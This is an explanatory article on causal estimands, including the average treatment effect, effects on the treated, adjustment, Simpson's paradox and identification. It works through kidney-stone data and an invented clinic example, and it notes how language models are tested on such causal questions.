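# Average treatment effects, natural indirect effects and counterfactual queries: telling causal estimands apart when language models compute them

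## Causal models, interventions and a worked example

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that studies how much causes change their effects, such as how much a drug changes recovery or a training scheme adds to wages. A causal estimand is the exact quantity that a causal question is about. "The effect of the drug" is ambiguous because it can mean the average change in recovery if everybody took the drug, the change among the people who in fact took it, or only the part of the change that bypasses some intermediate step, and these three quantities may differ. Two notations distinguish them. The first is "potential outcomes", which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational data in 1974. The second uses equations and graphs, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it from the 1990s on. Researchers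 now put such questions to language models as well, and they must settle which quantity a question is about before they can mark a model's answer right or wrong.

A single table of hospital data can yield several numbers that could each reasonably be called "the effect". The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an example from a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a small puncture.

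| | Open surgery: successes | Success rate | Small puncture: successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller stones | 81 of 87 | 93% | 234 of 270 | 87% |
| Larger stones | 192 of 263 | 73% | 55 of 80 | 69% |
| All patients | 273 of 350 | 78% | 289 of 350 | 83% |

Five different comparisons of surgery with the puncture can be correctly calculated from the same data. Over all patients, surgery looks about five points worse. It is six points better among patients with smaller stones and four points better among patients with larger stones. Averaging those two gains by how common each stone size is among all 700 patients gives 5.4 points, while weighting them by the stone sizes of the patients who had surgery gives 4.8.

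The reversal between the bottom row and the rows above it, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 77% of patients with larger stones had surgery, against 24% of those with smaller stones, and larger stones are harder to treat by either method. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. The same textbook reports a similar reversal in a regression of earnings on a job-training programme, where the programme's coefficient is about −8,506 with no other variables included and about +1,068 with all the background variables included.

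Whether to compare within rows depends on how the data came about. Suppose the rows had recorded blood pressure a week after treatment instead of stone size, with the same figures in every cell. The treatment may itself have changed blood pressure, so a comparison within rows would leave out any effect the treatment has through blood pressure. If nothing had influenced which treatment patients received, the bottom row would give the whole effect, and surgery would be the worse choice, even though the same counts favoured surgery when the rows recorded stone size.

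Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, generalizes this distinction. A concept is associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, as correlation and regression can, and causal if it cannot. Confounding is a causal concept, so no statistical test can detect it without some causal assumption. Adding more patients would not solve this, because the answer stays sensitive to the causal assumption at any sample size.

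### Estimand, estimator, estimate

An estimand is the quantity we want to know. An estimator is a rule for calculating an approximation of it from data, and an estimate is the result. In the kidney data, one estimand is the mean change in the chance of success if every patient had surgery rather than the puncture. The weighted average of the differences within stone sizes is an estimator, and 5.4 points is the estimate. The plain subtraction in the bottom row is also an estimator, and it would be a good one if the hospital had assigned treatments by tossing a coin.

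The paper *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers take much care over estimators and too little over what they are estimating. It recommends that every quantitative study first define its target without reference to any statistical model, and only then link that target to something that can be learned from the data. This advice is useful because a phrase like "the coefficient on treatment" sounds like a target but is only the output of an estimator.

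Usage of "estimand" varies. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) calls the quantity of interest the "query" and uses "estimand" for the formula that expresses the query in terms of data. Pearl's "query" is the estimand in the sense given above.

### Equations and arrows

The geneticist Sewall Wright made the earliest attempt to express causes mathematically, in the 1920s. For a disease X and a symptom Y, he would write y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. But rearranging the equation gives x = (y − u)/β, which reads as if the symptom caused the disease. To show the direction of causation, Wright added a diagram with an arrow from disease to symptom.

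A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved background term, together with a probability distribution for the background terms. Each equation is an assignment, meaning that the quantities on the right determine the one on the left and never the reverse. The functions can take any form, linear or nonlinear.

An invented clinic will serve as the example. Each patient has a mild or a severe case of some illness (Z = 0 or 1), gets a drug or does not (X), takes aspirin or does not (M), and recovers or does not (Y). Doctors give the drug more often to severe cases. The drug makes patients more likely to take aspirin, perhaps because it causes headaches, and aspirin has its own influence on recovery. The equations are:

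- Z = f_Z(U_Z)
- X = f_X(Z, U_X)
- M = f_M(X, U_M)
- Y = f_Y(Z, X, M, U_Y)

The four U's are the background terms. U_Y, for instance, covers all the factors other than severity, drug and aspirin that affect whether a patient recovers, including age and diet. Given one patient's four background values, the equations determine all the other variables for that patient. The model involves chance only because background values differ from patient to patient. Background terms resemble regression residuals, but residuals are uncorrelated with the regressors by construction. Because background terms represent real factors, whether they are correlated is a question of fact.

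A model's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. In this example, severity has arrows to the drug and recovery, the drug has arrows to aspirin and recovery, and aspirin has an arrow to recovery. Severity is therefore a confounder of the drug and recovery, and aspirin is a mediator, a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome.

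Most of the content of a causal graph lies in its missing arrows, because an arrow allows for a direct effect of any size, including zero, while a missing arrow rules one out. The clinic's graph has no arrow from severity to aspirin, so the assumption is that severity affects aspirin only through the drug. We can test this against data. If the graph is right, aspirin should be equally common in mild and severe cases among patients on the drug, and likewise among patients off it. Adding a sixth arrow from severity to aspirin would join every pair of variables, and no pattern in the records could then contradict the graph.

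### Setting a variable from outside

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside. In the model this means deleting the equation that normally determines X and putting X = x in its place. All the other equations stay. For do(X=1) in the clinic:

- Z = f_Z(U_Z)
- X = 1
- M = f_M(1, U_M)
- Y = f_Y(Z, 1, M, U_Y)

The intervention removes the arrow from severity to the drug, because doctors' judgement no longer affects who gets it. Severity still affects recovery, and the drug still affects aspirin use, so intervening on X also changes M. Applying the altered equations to the whole population's background values gives P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the share of patients who would recover if everyone had the drug. By contrast, P(Y=1 | X=1) is the share who recover among patients who get the drug without the intervention, and in this clinic those are mostly severe cases.

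The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged is called autonomy or modularity. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that it can fail when administering a treatment changes how patients behave or how anyone measures the outcome, because the function for Y then changes too. The notation also assumes that "setting X to x" describes one definite intervention. Obesity is the standard counterexample, since people can reach a given body-mass index in many ways, which may affect the heart differently.

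Making the same change to the equations for one patient at a time gives potential outcomes. Y_x is the value Y would take for a given case if X were set to x. Solving the equations with a patient's background values and X = 1 gives that patient's Y_1, and solving them with the same background values and X = 0 gives Y_0. The probability of an outcome under an intervention equals the share of cases whose potential outcome has that value, so the identity P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = P(Y_x=y) connects Pearl's notation to Neyman and Rubin's. Neyman and Rubin treat potential outcomes as primitives, whereas in a structural model they follow from the equations.

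A further assumption, consistency, links potential outcomes to data by stating that the observed outcome is Y_1 for a patient who took the drug and Y_0 for a patient who did not. The other outcome is never observed, so no record can contain Y_1 − Y_0 for a single patient. This is why much of the field concerns averages such as the average treatment effect, the mean of Y_1 − Y_0 over the population. Writing Y_1 with a single subscript also assumes that one patient's recovery does not depend on whether other patients got the drug, which is reasonable for headache drugs but false for vaccines.

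### Three rungs

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, or rungs of a ladder. About the clinic one might ask:

- Association: how often do patients who took the drug recover? This is P(Y=1 | X=1).
- Intervention: how often would patients recover if everyone took the drug? This is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).
- Counterfactual: this patient took the drug and recovered; would the patient have recovered without it? This is P(Y_0=1 | X=1, Y=1).

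The step from the second rung to the third is harder to see, but a bet that Wang and colleagues borrow from an earlier textbook illustrates it. Somebody offers you $10,000 if you call a coin toss correctly. You say heads and lose. Intervening to make you say heads rather than tails has no effect on your chance of winning, since either call wins half the time. But given that you said heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, so saying tails would have won you the $10,000. Both answers are correct, because in the counterfactual question we use what happened to infer how the coin landed, then keep that fixed while changing the call.

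*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that intervention questions look forward and counterfactual questions look back. The rule is rough, because the third, counterfactual rung also includes quantities about groups. For example, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places there the distribution of Y under do(X=x) among units whose observed treatment was x′. The do-notation cannot express this quantity, which combines the treatment people actually had with an outcome under a treatment they may not have had. Even specialists vary in how they classify such quantities. Wang and colleagues list the effect on the treated among estimands that some people call interventional, but later call it counterfactual.

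A complete structural causal model determines the answers on all three rungs of the ladder, but the answers on one rung do not generally determine those on the rung above. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes the hierarchy as strict in this sense. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) formalized the ladder in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

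The ladder has since become a way of organising tests for language models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, put questions to 28 models and filed each type of question under a rung. The average treatment effect went on the second, along with the direct effect that holds a mediator at a stated value. The effect on the treated, the natural direct and indirect effects and the probability of necessity all went on the third. (They also added a "rung 0" for working out which variable causes which.)

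### Identification

Data from a lower rung are never enough on their own to answer a higher-rung question, but with added assumptions they often are. Identification means showing when they are enough. An estimand is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix a single value for it. More exactly, as Pearl defines it in his 2009 survey, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the distribution of the data must also agree on the estimand.

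Data alone may not identify the result of an intervention. Suppose X and Y are both 0 in half the records and both 1 in the other half. X could be a coin toss that Y copies, or a hidden coin toss could set both, with X having no effect on Y. Both models fit the records, but they give different results if we set X to 1 for everybody. Y would be 1 in every case under the first model, but in only half the cases under the second. Collecting more records would not resolve this, but assuming that there is no hidden coin would make the result identifiable.

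Bareinboim (2025) describes the whole procedure as an engine that takes in a query, a model and data, and returns whether the query can be computed from them. The answer can be no, as in Pearl's survey's example of a clinical trial in which some patients ignore their random assignment. Patients are told at random whether to take the drug, but unrecorded traits may influence both who complies and who recovers. Without further assumptions, the trial yields only a range of possible values for the effect of taking the drug.

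Even a perfect trial can't answer some third-rung, or counterfactual, questions. If the treatment and control groups have the same death rate, for example, it could mean that the treatment did nothing, or that it killed some patients and saved as many others.

All effects of interventions are identifiable when the graph has no cycles, the background terms are independent of one another and the data cover every variable in the model. The clinic meets these conditions as long as somebody records severity. But independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. Wang and colleagues measure how much it restricts a model with one covariate, one treatment and one outcome, all binary. Without restrictions, the joint distribution of the potential outcomes has 127 free dimensions. Assuming no unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome is enough to identify the average treatment effect, and it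 still leaves 123. Assuming independent background terms leaves only 19. Most of the 104 extra constraints relate what would happen to a person under one treatment to what would happen under another, so not even a randomised experiment could test them. We can stipulate independence here because the clinic is invented, but we would have to justify it for a real clinic.

### The numbers

The clinic's probabilities are these.

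| | Mild (Z=0) | Severe (Z=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of getting the drug | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of taking aspirin, without the drug | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of taking aspirin, with the drug | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability of recovery: neither drug nor aspirin | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of recovery: aspirin only | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of recovery: drug only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
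| Probability of recovery: both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each of the two aspirin rows has the same entry in every column because the graph has no arrow from severity to aspirin. The effect of aspirin on a patient depends on whether the patient also has the drug, and the effect of the drug depends on severity. Without those two dependences, several of the estimands would be equal, and we couldn't use the example to tell them apart.

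If 1,000 patients matched the probabilities exactly, the clinic's records would look like this.

| | No aspirin: patients | Recovered | Aspirin: patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, no drug | 320 | 192 | 80 | 56 |
| Mild, drug | 40 | 24 | 60 | 48 |
| Severe, no drug | 80 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Severe, drug | 160 | 48 | 240 | 144 |

Of the 500 patients on the drug, 400 are severe cases, compared with 100 of the 500 patients not on it. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for severity means comparing mostly severe cases with mostly mild ones, which is the same problem as in the kidney-stone example.

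These probabilities do not determine the equations behind them. As Wang and colleagues point out, different functions with different background terms can produce the same distribution. In the clinic example, let U_Y be a random number between 0 and 1, and let a patient recover whenever it falls below the probability in the table. Then every mild patient who would recover on the drug alone would also recover on the drug and aspirin together. Alternatively, let U_Y consist of eight separate draws, one for each combination of severity, drug and aspirin, so that a patient's outcome under one combination carries no information about their outcome under another. Both versions produce the records above and predict the same result for any randomised trial of recovery. They differ about individual patients, for instance in how likely it is that someone who took the drug and recovered would have recovered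 without it.

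## The conditional difference and the average treatment effect

The conditional difference is E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0], the observed difference in mean outcome between the treated and the untreated. The average treatment effect (ATE) is E[Y_1 − Y_0], the mean effect of treating the whole population rather than nobody. In do-notation, the ATE is E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)].

In the invented clinic, 264 of the 500 patients on the drug recovered (0.528), and 270 of the 500 off it did (0.540). The conditional difference is therefore −0.012, but the ATE is +0.18. An analyst who mistook the conditional difference for the drug's effect would call the drug slightly harmful, even though giving it to everybody would lead to 18 more recoveries per hundred patients than giving it to nobody.

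The numbers differ because conditioning, unlike intervening, selects a subset of the patients. The figure of 0.528 comes only from patients on the drug, who are mostly severe cases, whereas the ATE covers all 1,000 patients, half of whom are severe cases.

The conditional difference is still the right number for some purposes. If an insurer knows only that a patient is on the drug, its best forecast of the patient's chance of recovery is 0.528, since such a patient has an 80% chance of being a severe case. It is a mistake to use that figure to decide whether to prescribe. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the conditional difference the "prima facie" causal effect, meaning the effect on first impression.

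The same textbook has a simulation with a much larger gap. The treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average, but the patients it helps are those who would do best without it. A "perfect doctor" knows the treatment's effect on each patient and treats only those it will not harm. The treated patients then score 2.17 higher than the untreated. If a doctor assigns treatment by coin toss instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

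### The adjustment formula

To calculate the effect from the clinic's records, we can split the population by severity. The recovery rate under an intervention is the rate at each level of severity, weighted by how common that level is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Both factors on the right still contain a do, but the assumptions in the graph allow us to remove it.

- P(z | do(x)) = P(z), because the drug does not affect severity. If everyone got the drug, half the patients would still be severe cases.
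- P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z), because among patients of equal severity only the background term U_X decides who gets the drug, and U_X is independent of everything else that affects recovery. Among mild cases, it is as if the doctors were tossing a coin that comes up "drug" one time in five.

Substituting gives the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Ordinary probability gives a very similar expression for the conditional quantity:

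P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Adjustment and conditioning differ only in their weights. Adjustment weights both groups by the severity mix of the whole population, while conditioning weights each group by its own severity mix.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate on the drug | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Recovery rate off the drug | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
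| Share of patients on the drug | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of patients off the drug | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the population's weights, recovery is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.60 on the drug and 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.42 without it, so the ATE is 0.18. With each group's own weights, recovery is 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.528 on the drug and 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.540 without it.

We can reach the same answer by reweighting patients. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives the distribution after an intervention as the original distribution divided by the probability of the treatment given its direct causes. Mild cases had a 0.2 chance of getting the drug, so each mild patient on it counts as five, and the 72 recoveries among them become 360. Severe cases had a 0.8 chance, so their 192 recoveries become 240. The total is 600 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or 0.60 again.

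Both calculations need some treated and some untreated patients at every level of severity. If doctors had given the drug to every severe case, the records would contain no recovery rate for untreated severe cases, and no formula could supply one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that this happens easily when a study splits patients by many characteristics, because some groups will contain only treated or only untreated people.

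### Simpson's paradox

The clinic data are an example of Simpson's paradox. The drug raises recovery by 10 points among mild cases and 26 points among severe ones, yet patients on the drug recover slightly less often overall. The kidney-stone data have the same pattern.

The reversal can occur in observed rates but not in causal effects across groups that the treatment leaves unchanged. The ATE is the average of the groups' effects, weighted by group size, so it is positive if every group's effect is positive. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) states this as a "sure-thing" theorem: an action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation makes it more likely in the whole population, provided the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. A table split by blood pressure after treatment may fail that condition, because the treatment can change blood pressure.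 Pearl thinks the paradox surprises people because they read the rates as effects, and they correctly believe that a drug cannot harm both men and women while helping people in general.

Statisticians were slow to describe the problem in these terms. Karl Pearson and colleagues noticed in 1899 that associations can vanish when groups are combined, as did Udny Yule in 1903. Edward Simpson observed in 1951 that sometimes the combined table gives the sensible reading and sometimes the separate tables do, depending on the context of the data. In 1981 Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed that no statistical criterion could choose between the tables, since opposite decisions can be right for identical data. They considered describing the problem in causal terms but decided against it because causation did not seem well defined to them.

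Splitting the data as finely as possible does not always give the right answer. In an example from Pearl's paper, students who smoke might get higher grades overall, lower grades at every age, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. The paper also describes a graph with five background variables in which adjusting for one more at each step can reverse the sign every time, and the correct answer keeps switching between the combined and the separate tables. A reversal therefore shows that the choice of variables matters, but not which choice is right.

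### Finding the right variables in the graph

In a causal graph, a path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Paths that follow the arrows from X to Y carry the effect of X on Y. A back-door path between X and Y begins with an arrow into X, and it can produce an association between them even when X has no effect on Y. The clinic example has one back-door path, drug ← severity → recovery.

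Whether a path carries an association depends on which variables we condition on, meaning which ones we hold fixed in the comparison. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path closes the path, unless that variable is a collider, which means that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider already closes the path, and conditioning on it, or on anything it affects, can open the path.

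The back-door criterion uses these rules to choose which variables to adjust for. A set of variables satisfies it if the set contains no descendant of X (something X affects, directly or indirectly) and closes every back-door path from X to Y. The adjustment formula then gives the effect. In the clinic example, severity meets both conditions. Aspirin meets neither, because the drug affects it and it does not lie on the back-door path.

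Adjusting for a common cause of treatment and outcome is not always enough to remove confounding. Pearl's 2009 survey has a graph in which one variable is a common cause of X and Y and also a collider on another path between them. Leaving it out keeps one back-door path open, but adjusting for it alone opens another. Also adjusting for any one of four other variables closes the second path, so an analyst can choose whichever is cheapest to measure.

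The survey also gives a shortcut, which is to adjust for all the direct causes of X. This is always sufficient if we have recorded them all and the background terms are independent. In a hospital, that would mean recording everything that directly influenced the prescription, but we wouldn't need to know what influences recovery.

Economists and statisticians commonly adjust for covariates by matching, weighting or regression. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) observes that the back-door criterion typically leads to these same methods, and that the graph adds a way to choose the variables. The choice of method still affects the estimate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that the coefficient on treatment in a simple linear regression equals the ATE if the covariates remove all confounding and the linear model is correct, which requires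 the effect to be the same at every value of the covariates.

### When the two quantities coincide

If no back-door path is open, the conditional difference equals the ATE and no adjustment is needed. Random assignment guarantees this. When a coin flip determines who gets the drug, severity no longer affects treatment, so the graph has no arrow from severity to the drug. Both groups then have the population's mix of mild and severe cases, so P(z | x) equals P(z) and the two formulas become the same. Randomisation also balances causes that nobody has thought of, which adjustment cannot do. In a small trial the groups can still differ by chance, but the resulting error in the estimate shrinks as the trial grows.

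There would also be no confounding if severity affected prescriptions but not recovery, even though the groups would differ in severity. The conditional difference and the average treatment effect can also be equal by accident, when one back-door path raises the conditional difference and another lowers it by the same amount. They would no longer be equal if doctors changed how they prescribe.

Pearl's 1995 paper turns the comparison of seeing and doing into a general test, Rule 2 of the do-calculus. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. For a single treatment, Rule 2 works as follows:

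1. Erase every arrow that leaves the treatment, which removes its effects and keeps its causes.
2. Look for open paths between treatment and outcome in what remains, given the variables we are conditioning on.
3. If there are none, replace do(X=x) with the plain observation X=x.

In the clinic example, erasing the arrows from the drug to aspirin and to recovery leaves the path through severity, which is open, so P(y | do(x)) need not equal P(y | x). Conditioning on severity closes the path, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z), which is the second replacement in the derivation above. The other replacement, P(z | do(x)) = P(z), comes from Rule 3, which gives the conditions for dropping an intervention that does not affect a variable. Rule 1 does the same for irrelevant observations. In 1995 Pearl left open whether the three rules could derive every identifiable effect, and later work, completed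 in 2006, proved that they can.

### Adjusting for more variables

Since adjusting for severity corrected the sign, an analyst might want to adjust for aspirin too, because the clinic recorded it and it affects recovery. The results for every choice are:

| Adjusted for | Difference in recovery |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.012 |
| Aspirin | −0.088 |
| Severity | +0.180 |
| Severity and aspirin | +0.116 |

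Only the third row is the ATE. Adjusting for aspirin alone gives a worse answer than no adjustment. Adjusting for aspirin as well as severity removes more than a third of the effect, because some patients recover because the drug led them to take aspirin, and a comparison at a fixed level of aspirin use leaves out those recoveries.

One might hope that 0.116 is at least the drug's direct effect, the part that bypasses aspirin. It is not the natural direct effect, which keeps each patient's aspirin use as it would be without the drug and comes to 0.08 here. The figure of 0.116 averages the drug's effect over four kinds of patient, weighted by how many of each the records contain:

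- mild, no aspirin: effect 0, weight 0.36
- mild, aspirin: effect 0.1, weight 0.14
- severe, no aspirin: effect 0.1, weight 0.24
- severe, aspirin: effect 0.3, weight 0.26

These weights depend on how the doctors prescribed the drug. Severe cases take more aspirin only because they get the drug more often. If the doctors had tossed a fair coin to decide who got the drug, the same calculation would give 0.110, although the drug would work as before and the ATE would still be 0.18.

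In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) sort regression controls into good, neutral and bad by drawing small graphs and checking the paths in each. When the target is the ATE, mediators are bad controls. So are variables that a mediator affects, because controlling for them partly controls for the mediator. A variable that affects only the outcome is neutral because including it causes no bias, though it can make the estimate more precise.

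Their examples also show that timing is a poor guide to which variables to control for, since controlling for some pre-treatment variables does harm and controlling for some post-treatment variables does not. For example, if an unmeasured confounder already biases the comparison, controlling for a variable that influences only the treatment amplifies the bias in linear models. This is because it removes differences in treatment that were unrelated to the confounder, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of the differences that remain. Pearl's 2009 survey therefore urges great caution about the prevailing practice of conditioning on as many pre-treatment measurements as possible, and reports that simulations by other researchers confirmed the danger.

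### Colliders

Adjustment can also create an association where none existed. In an example from Pearl's paper on Simpson's paradox, someone tosses two coins and records the result only if at least one lands tails. The coins are independent, but in the recorded tosses, whenever one shows heads the other must show tails.

The same can happen in a medical study. In a hypothetical trial of a useless drug, a coin toss decides which of 400 patients get it, and half of each group recovers. Everyone who took the drug returns the follow-up questionnaire, and so does everyone who recovered, but the 100 untreated patients who stayed ill do not. Among patients who returned it, the recovery rate is 50% with the drug and 100% without it. The drug looks very harmful despite the randomisation, because returning the questionnaire is a common effect of treatment and recovery, and the analysis includes only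 people who returned it.

A collider can also be a shared effect of one variable that influences treatment and another that influences the outcome. Suppose anxious patients are more likely to ask for a drug and also visit the doctor more often, while patients with weak lungs visit more often and recover less. The number of past visits looks like a confounder because it precedes treatment and predicts both treatment and recovery. But if anxiety doesn't affect recovery and weak lungs don't affect treatment, the comparison is unbiased without adjusting for visits. Among patients with many visits, those who are not anxious are more likely to have weak lungs, so adjusting for visits creates an association between the drug and recovery that the drug did not cause.

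Several epidemiological studies found, oddly, that heavier smoking went with a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. *Regression and Causality* (2020) says that collider bias can explain this finding, since the regressions included a covariate that opened a path between smoking and the disease. In *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) derived formulas for the size of the bias when every variable is binary, along with simple conditions for its sign. Such formulas can help an analyst who cannot tell whether a variable is a confounder or a collider work out how much error a wrong choice could cause.

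### When nobody recorded the confounder

Suppose the clinic had recorded the drug, aspirin and recovery but not severity. We could no longer adjust for severity, and the ATE would not be identifiable. We can prove this by finding just one other model that fits the same records and assumptions but has a different ATE.

Imagine a clinic where severity plays no part and a fair coin decides who gets the drug. Patients take aspirin at the same rates as before. Their recovery rates are 0.52 with neither drug nor aspirin, 0.62 with aspirin only, 0.36 with the drug only and 0.64 with both. This clinic would produce the same records of drug, aspirin and recovery as the original, but its ATE is −0.012 instead of +0.18. If we cannot rule out a hidden common cause, the records are compatible with both a helpful drug and a slightly harmful one.

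We can still put limits on the ATE. Of 1,000 patients, 264 took the drug and recovered, 236 took it and did not recover, and 500 did not take it, of whom 270 recovered. If everyone had taken it, between 264 and 764 would have recovered. If nobody had, between 270 and 770 would have recovered. The ATE therefore lies between −0.506 and +0.494. *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data* (2021) credits such limits, which hold for any causal graph, to Jin Tian and Pearl. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so it is not enough by itself to tell whether a treatment helps. The midpoint is not a safe estimate either, since here it is −0.006, which has the wrong sign.

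Unmeasured confounding does not always make an effect unidentifiable. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) notes that the back-door criterion is not complete, meaning that it can miss cases where an effect is identifiable. One such case is front-door adjustment, which works through a mediator. Pearl's example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with an unrecorded gene that might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. Assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the gene does not influence tar except through smoking. We can then measure the effect of smoking on tar directly, measure the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting for smoking, and combine the two:

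P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The front-door method would fail in the clinic because the drug also affects recovery directly. The formula leaves out this direct effect, so it would give 0.076 rather than 0.18. The method requires a recorded mediator to carry the whole effect. This is a strict requirement, and researchers are still looking for weaker conditions, as in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026).

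Another approach uses an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The usual example is random assignment in a trial where some patients don't follow their assignment. If being told to take a drug raises the share of patients taking it by 50 percentage points and the recovery rate by 10, dividing 10 by 50 suggests an effect of 0.2. This equals the ATE if the effect is the same for everyone. If effects vary, the trial generally gives only a range for the ATE, although Pearl notes that the upper and lower limits are equal for certain distributions.

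Several partial measurements can sometimes replace a missing one. Pearl's 1995 paper opens with farmers who fumigate their soil against eelworms to improve their oat crop. Their choice of which plots to treat depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. Under the assumed graph, eelworm counts before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season are enough to identify the total effect of fumigation on the crop. If a hidden variable also affected both the end-of-season count and the crop, the effect would no longer be identifiable.

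So a question such as "what is the average effect of this drug?" can have three kinds of correct answer: a number, a range, or a statement that the data and assumptions do not determine the effect. The clinic's answer is 0.18 if severity is recorded and "not determined" if it is not. In the second case, −0.012 would be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. Chen and colleagues therefore had reason to test language models on causal effect identification separately from calculating the ATE.

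## Effects on the treated, the untreated and subgroups

The clinic's ATE of 0.18 averages two quite different effects, 0.10 for mild cases and 0.26 for severe ones. Few decisions affect mild and severe cases in the same proportions as the whole population, so the ATE is often the wrong average to act on. Three other estimands average the same individual effects, Y_1 − Y_0, over part of the population:

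- The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) is E[Y_1 − Y_0 | X=1], the mean effect among those who in fact had the treatment. Many authors call it the ATT.
- The effect on the untreated is E[Y_1 − Y_0 | X=0], the mean effect among those who did not have it. Its abbreviations include ATU, ATC and ETU.
- The conditional ATE is E[Y_1 − Y_0 | Z=z], the mean effect among those who share some characteristic, such as a severe case of the illness.

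Treated and untreated patients of equal severity have the same mean effect, because severity is the only thing that influences both the prescription and recovery. The ETT and the effect on the untreated therefore differ only because the two groups contain different shares of mild and severe cases.

| | Share mild (effect 0.10) | Share severe (effect 0.26) | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.228 |
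| Patients off the drug | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.132 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.180 |

Half the patients are on the drug, so the ATE is halfway between the other two. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, give the general formula for any Z that satisfies the back-door criterion:

P(Y_x=y | X=x′) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x′)

This is the adjustment formula with one change: the weights come from the group that actually had treatment x′, not from the whole population.

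Reweighting individual patients also gives the ETT, but with different weights from those for the ATE. According to *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability weights* (2020), each treated patient counts once, and each untreated patient counts e/(1 − e) times, where e is the probability of treatment given the covariates. An untreated mild case in the clinic then counts as a quarter of a patient and an untreated severe case as four. The 248 recoveries among untreated mild cases become 62, and the 22 among untreated severe cases become 88. That makes 150 recoveries per 500 patients, so 30% of the patients on the drug would have recovered without it. 52.8% of them did recover, so the ETT is again 0.228.

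Computing the ETT requires untreated patients comparable to every treated one, while the ATE also requires treated patients comparable to every untreated one. If the doctors had never given the drug to mild cases, we could not compute the ATE from the records, but we could still compute the ETT, which would be 0.26.

### Withdrawing, extending and targeting

*Demystifying causal inference estimands* (Heiss, 2024) describes the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) as the effect of withholding a treatment from the people who use it, and the effect on the untreated as the effect of extending it to people who do not. This reading comes from *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies* (Greifer and Stuart, 2021), which defines an estimand by its target population.

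Withdrawing the drug would lose the clinic 114 recoveries among the 500 patients who now take it, and extending it to the other 500 would gain 66. The ATE corresponds to the sum, 180 recoveries per 1,000 patients, because it compares treating everyone with treating nobody. A clinic that already treats half its patients is not choosing between those two options.

In Heiss's simulated population of 1,500 people, bed nets lower a malaria risk score by 15.0 points on average, 16.3 among those who use them and 13.6 among those who don't. Heiss illustrates the ATE with a health ministry that is considering free nets for everyone. But 785 of these people already use a net, so most of the programme's added benefit would come from the other 715, and the effect on the untreated seems the better guide. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer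 for stroke researchers, includes a similar question about what would have happened if special stroke ambulances had reached patients who live outside the ambulances' current area.

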